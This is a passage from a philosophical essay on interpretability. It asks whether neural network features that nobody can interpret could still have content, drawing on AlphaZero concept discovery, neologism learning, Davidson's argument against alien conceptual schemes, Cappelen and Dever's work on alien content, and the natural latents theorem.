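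Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), introduced the method. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one, and looked for directions in its activations that separated the two. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero got better at choosing the right moves after training on positions that illustrated the concept. The concept also had to be easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

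Four top grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. They solved puzzles on their own, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and then solved new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

With only four players, it is hard to tell how much others would benefit. Comparing each player with their own earlier score also can't separate learning a new concept from getting used to the puzzles. More importantly, the researchers had already discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another network. The players' success shows that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but not how many they can't learn.

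In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this standard, the set of human concepts grows whenever someone learns a new one. The grandmasters were scored on the moves they chose, so their scores are evidence that they could use the concepts, but not that they could explain them. Still, the gap was in what people had learned so far, which gives us no reason to think that a conceptual description is impossible.

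### New words for a model's concepts

Researchers can also invent a word and teach it to a model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. To teach it a word for single-sentence answers, they added a request containing the new word to a range of questions. They then adjusted the word's vector until the model gave such answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and that of the training examples.

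They then asked the model what the words meant, although it had never seen a definition. It described the word for incorrect answers as meaning "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To test a description, the researchers replaced the new word with it and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

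Some synonyms made little sense to people but still worked. When the researchers asked for a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer, Gemma gave "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The word's effect on the models is the strange part, since the concept is just brevity.

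A description can pass this test by producing the right behaviour without having the right meaning. The longer description of the word for incorrect answers included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to refuse to engage fully. It scored 127%, higher than the training examples, presumably because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer, though most people would distinguish the two.

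The researchers also taught Gemma a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when it had only a few examples. People can understand this definition but would struggle to recognise such an answer by reading it, so if having a concept is an ability, most people lack this one.

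In all these experiments, the researchers chose the concept first and supplied examples of it. They haven't yet used a new word to name something unfamiliar that they discovered inside a model. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, argues that human languages aren't rich enough to describe what models learn. It also acknowledges that nobody knows under what conditions models can describe a new word in this way.

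### States that nobody has put into words

Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2's autoencoder features by how likely each was to be a multidimensional feature. The group for days of the week came 9th. The researchers don't know why they found so few multidimensional features that they could interpret. There may not be many, or the researchers may have failed to recognise what some of the high-scoring groups represent.

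Chess offers another possible example. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations", which is one explanation, but the low accuracy shows only that they couldn't easily read those concepts there. The deeper layers might store the same concepts in another format, or mostly encode which move to play.

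*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that image classifiers also use certain textures that help them predict what a picture shows but that people don't use. We can describe such a texture by what the network uses it for, as "a pattern that predicts cats", but this description doesn't help us recognise it.

In each of these cases, the description might be missing because of a flaw in the tool, as it was when the autoencoder left a gap in "starts with S". A description might also exist but be hard to find. Someone who didn't think to place numbers on a circle could study the list 0, 8, 16, 97, 105 for a long time without seeing why those numbers belong together. Human concepts would be unable to describe the state at all only if neither explanation were true.

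A convincing example would be a state that different tools recover and that affects what the model does, but that people still can't predict after trying mathematics, examples and new words. None of these studies provides one. Naming such a state would not tell people what it stands for, or whether it stands for anything, even if a model responded reliably to the name.

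## Whether a state that nobody can interpret can have content

Nobody has shown that any state in a neural network is beyond human interpretation, but we can ask what would follow if one were. Suppose Ann finds a feature, Q, in her booking model. Several tools recover it, and switching it off raises the share of double bookings from 2% to 9%, but no label, formula or new word lets anyone predict when Q will be active. Some philosophers would say Q has no content if nobody could ever interpret it. Others would say it may have alien content, which people do not or cannot express.

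### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives the best-known argument against concepts entirely unlike ours. The argument is about speakers and their languages, and goes roughly like this:

1. Two groups have different conceptual schemes, or systems of concepts, only if they speak languages that can't be translated into each other.
2. To make sense of a language that we can't translate at all, we need some other way to tell that it is a language.
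3. One proposal is that a language organises the world or experience. But organising something means arranging the things in it, so we would have to recognise many of the same things, and could translate a good deal.
4. Another proposal is that a language fits the world or experience. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable.
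5. We don't understand what truth is for a language apart from translation.
6. So we can't make sense of a wholly untranslatable language, or of the alien scheme that would go with it.

To support step 3, Davidson imagines someone who has to organise a closet but not the shoes and shirts in it, and who wouldn't know what to do. Step 5 relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. A theory of truth for French, stated in English, should imply that "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. The words after "if and only if" translate the French sentence, so we couldn't supply them without a translation.

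A shorter argument is that any evidence that we couldn't interpret an activity would also be evidence that it wasn't speech. Davidson thinks this is true but unsatisfactory as it stands, because it nearly makes translatability part of the definition of a language. He finds it more credible given how closely speech depends on belief. Asserting something requires finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly attribute these to people whose words we can't translate.

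If we can translate only part of a language, we have to assume that its speakers are right about most things. The remaining differences could then be in their beliefs or in their concepts, as with the stranger who says "It's raining" on a dry day. Davidson thinks that no general principle or evidence can decide between the two, so we could never have grounds to judge that other people's concepts are radically different from ours. But he also thinks that the claim that everyone shares one conceptual scheme makes no more sense than the claim that schemes differ.

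Ann understands most of what her model writes, so Q is a gap in an interpretation that otherwise works. Davidson accepts that we can make sense of local gaps against a background of successful translation. His argument therefore allows that Q could have a content Ann can't express. The argument counts more strongly against the idea of an AI whose whole activity has a meaning we can't understand. Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses it against M. Beatrice Fazi's proposal that a language model builds a self-enclosed world. Denson thinks if a model's words have meaning, they are about the same world people talk about.

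### Objections to Davidson

Something might exist even if we can't conceive of it. McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can't form the concept of an alien scheme but allows that there might be many such schemes. Davidson could answer that if the phrase "alien scheme" makes no sense to us, we haven't described anything that might exist. Step 5 seems easier to resist, because Tarski's test shows that we need a translation to say in English when a foreign sentence is true, but not that the sentence needs a translation to be true.

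In *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, Eklund imagines an explorer who returns from a distant planet. Its inhabitants have successful science and advanced technology, but their words belong to none of our linguistic categories. The explorer learned their language by living among them, although she can't translate it into ours. If her story is coherent, step 2 can be answered, because the inhabitants' success and her ability to join in are evidence that they have a language. Eklund leaves open whether we should believe her.

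Step 1 is also doubtful. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates when he moves from the claim that there are no untranslatable languages to the claim that there are no alternative conceptual schemes. The link between concepts and language is even weaker for neural networks. AlphaZero doesn't speak, but grandmasters seem to have learned some of its chess concepts by studying its moves.

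### Cappelen and Dever on alien content

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) describes an imaginary community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else for the cause. It picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of one crucial factor. The factor could be a known disease, or it could cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would hardly know what to look for.

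In this case people at least know that the system is sorting things into a category, and they might learn the category from examples. Cappelen and Dever also describe a map-making AI that keeps redesigning its own methods until its maps contain nothing like names or predicates. Even ordinary English words may not have familiar content. Cappelen and Dever suggest that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might use sentences that look just like ours to express constraints on probabilities rather than truth conditions.

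Cappelen and Dever give two replies to the claim that we can always translate. We might recognise an activity as intelligent sorting and still have no category of our own that groups things in the same way. We might also be unable to begin interpreting, because radical interpretation requires beliefs and desires, rational action or knowledge, and an AI system may have none of these. A follower of Davidson could accept the second reply and conclude that the system has no content either. Cappelen and Dever therefore need some other account of where the system's content comes from.

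In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that most existing accounts of content don't work for AI systems, because philosophers modelled them on human beings. If words get their meaning from speakers' intentions, for example, a system without intentions can't mean anything. They give the example of Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. She points to one neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank replies that no single point in the network means anything. Lucie doesn't see how a series of meaningless steps could add up to an assessment of her credit.

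In their book, they proposed generalizing theories of human content to cover AI as well. The later paper considers an alien metasemantics, on which the facts that give an AI system's states their content are quite different from those that give human states theirs. GPT-3 was trained on the web archive Common Crawl, so perhaps what "snow is white" means when GPT-3 produces it depends on how the archive selects and stores text.

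If almost any fact could determine content, content would be everywhere. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this worry with Alex, who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing because its quartz crystals are in a certain place. They answer that a theory must show how the facts it cites could serve the purposes for which we attribute content, such as assessing what a system does. They contrast the rock with an imaginary AI that guides the global economy. The contents of its outputs might be probability distributions over game strategies, if attributing these contents made the best sense of how well it does its job.

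By this standard, Q's effect on double bookings isn't enough to give it content. A cooling fan might have the same effect, if the computer made more mistakes when it overheated. For Q to have content, attributing that content to it would have to help us assess what the model is doing.

### Eklund on what makes a language alien

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund distinguishes several senses of "alien". A language might have odd category words, like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before then. Eklund doesn't count such a language as alien, because "grue" is still a predicate. More radically, a language might have no names or predicates, or its descriptive sentences might have no truth conditions. Eklund thinks these more radical languages are possible, mainly because he finds no good argument that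 they aren't.

But strange symbols can have ordinary contents. A language could use "Socrates Plato" to mean that Socrates is identical to Plato. Eklund therefore distinguishes whether something represents at all from whether it represents anything alien. Ann's failure to label Q doesn't answer either question. If Q just marks some inputs and not others, as researchers usually assume of features, it is probably more like the predicate "grue" than like a part of speech that we lack.

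In *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's book of the same name, Mahant (2025) asks how anyone could spot alien content. We can examine a representation's vehicle, but we need a theory of how vehicles relate to contents to tell whether its content is unfamiliar. Without one, we couldn't even rule out that ordinary English has alien content.

### What the four readings say about Q

On the content reading, Q can have content that nobody can state. If training kept Q because its information about some condition helped the model, then on a teleosemantic theory Q represents that condition, whether or not people have a word for it. This would be hard to confirm, because researchers can't measure how much information Q carries about a condition they can't identify.

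On the functional reading, nobody has found a correct label for Q yet, and finding one would leave nothing else to discover about Q's meaning. Even a formula with a million terms that no person could follow would be a correct label if it predicted Q's activity and effects on new texts.

An interpretationist's answer depends on whose interpretations count. If the best interpretation of the model must be one that people could give, Q doesn't stand for anything. But Dennett's real patterns can exist without anyone noticing them, so Q could stand for something under an interpretation that only another kind of mind could produce.

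Ann's case is harder to explain on the expressive reading than on the others, because she has no disposition to interpret Q as standing for anything in particular. Yet she can wonder whether Q stands for something, and she seems to understand the question.

### What an expressivist could say

Ann has no view about Q yet, which is different from thinking that it stands for nothing. Similarly, someone who hears Finnish for the first time has no reason to think it is gibberish. On the expressive reading, denying that any concept is present would express a readiness to reject every interpretation of Q, and Ann isn't ready to do that. If Ben proposed a label that predicted Q's activity well, she would accept it and probably add that Q had stood for this all along.

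The pairs of worlds and schemes of interpretation can represent Ann's state of mind, in which she leaves open some schemes that assign Q a content and others that don't. This works well as long as she could come to adopt any of these schemes. But she could never use a scheme that assigns Q a content no human being could express. Although she can describe such a scheme in general terms, as we can talk about numbers too long for anyone to write down, the expressivist still has to explain what it is for her to leave it open.

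Ann might be ready to defer to a better-equipped interpreter, such as one with a perfect memory or senses that people lack. She would then have to recognise that it was interpreting. Davidson discusses a similar case, in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian correctly. An AI interpreter would raise the same doubt. If a second model predicted Q's activity on every new text, Ann would know that it had the relevant information, but not yet that it took Q to stand for anything.

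Appealing to an ideal interpreter may also give the attribution truth conditions again. "An interpreter with a perfect memory and all the evidence would take Q to stand for something" is a claim about what someone would do, and it has ordinary truth conditions. If this is what Ann's attribution means, the expressive reading becomes a form of interpretationism.

The expressivist can avoid this by asking what makes the interpreter ideal. If it is only memory and evidence, Ann could accept the claim and still wonder whether to follow such an interpreter, who might have peculiar standards. If an ideal interpreter is one who interprets things as they ought to be interpreted, then to call someone ideal is to endorse their standards, and an expressivist can explain that endorsement like any other. Ann's attribution would then have truth conditions only in the minimal sense that she can call it true,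 which a global expressivist can accept.

This answer is consistent, but it gives Ann very little guidance. She would be endorsing an interpretation without knowing what it is. Two ideal interpreters might also disagree, as Brown and Jones did about Ella, and Ann would have no way to choose between them.

The expressivist seems better off stopping at a partial interpretation. Cappelen and Dever describe ways to relate alien content to our own without translating it, by finding a content of ours that is similar to it, overlaps with it, or plays the same role for us. A description of a painting, for example, captures only some of what the painting represents. They also point out that someone who thinks all language describes the world can interpret another person's "ouch" as "I am in pain", which isn't quite right but makes sense of most of what the person does.

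Ann might similarly interpret Q as having something to do with clashes between appointments. Expecting more double bookings when she switches Q off is only a prediction, but she has begun to interpret Q if she also counts its activity as a false alarm when no clash is possible. The expressive reading allows for this, because a disposition to interpret can be vague or incomplete.

People could name Q's content without learning what it is. Cappelen and Dever imagine defining "gloobish" as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", which would let people use the word without learning anything about the feature. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, is more optimistic and argues that human languages could borrow the meaning of any alien word by stipulation. But Richardson distinguishes knowing what a word stands for, under some description, from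 being able to have the thought it expresses. People might manage only the first with alien words. The stipulation also assumes that the alien word has a meaning, and Ann doesn't know whether Q has any content.

### When one agent's categories must match another's

We can ask when a translation of a state has to exist, rather than whether anyone has interpreted the state. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two things they can observe, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains these observations with a latent, a variable they don't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin.

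Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other once we know the value of Bob's latent B, so that B accounts for everything that connects them. Suppose also that X₁ alone is enough to work out Alice's latent A, and so is X₂ alone. Information about A is then part of what connects X₁ and X₂, so B must contain it. A is therefore a function of B. If the conditions hold only approximately, then

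H(A | B) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂,

where H(A | B) is the remaining uncertainty about A, in bits, and the errors ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far B and A fall short of their respective conditions.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. B is the coin's bias, and A is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The batches are independent once we know the bias, so ε₁ is 0. The same side nearly always comes up more often in the second batch, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about A. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about A.

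Bob could also use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since either trivially accounts for the connection between them. So Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of whatever Bob uses only if she can work it out from either observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets this condition and also accounts for everything that connects the observations. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can translate the other's.

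The guarantee may not extend to single features. Suppose a building is either warm or cold throughout, and each of two rooms has a lamp that is on or off at random. Alice's latent is whether the building is warm, which is natural because it can be determined from either room and is all the rooms have in common. Bob uses two states. One is active when the first room's lamp is on, and the other is active when either the building is warm or that lamp is on, but not both. Together these determine whether the building is warm, as the theorem requires. But the second state alone is active half the time in a warm building and half the time in a cold one. Someone trying to label it using only the concept of warmth would find no pattern, and Q could be hard to interpret for the same reason.

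Human categories are guaranteed to determine Q only if Q can be worked out from either of two observations and human categories account for everything that connects the two observations. People and the model would also have to divide what they observe into the same two parts and make the same predictions about both.

People and language models probably do not meet these conditions. In an earlier post, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell say they don't know how to handle agents whose predictions agree only approximately. They ran a clustering program twice on measurements of about 150 iris flowers, with different starting points. Each run's labels contained about 1.57 bits of information, of which 0.22 bits remained uncertain given the other run's labels. The labels matched fairly closely, but both runs used the same four measurements. Wentworth is usually willing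 to assume that agents at least agree on which things are near each other in space and time, but this is less obvious for a model that receives only text.

Natural latents also don't always exist, and two categories may match even when no theorem guarantees it. If all the conditions held for Q, Ann would know that her own categories determine its value. But the function from her categories to that value could be a table with ten million rows, and she could look up the value without any idea how to interpret Q.
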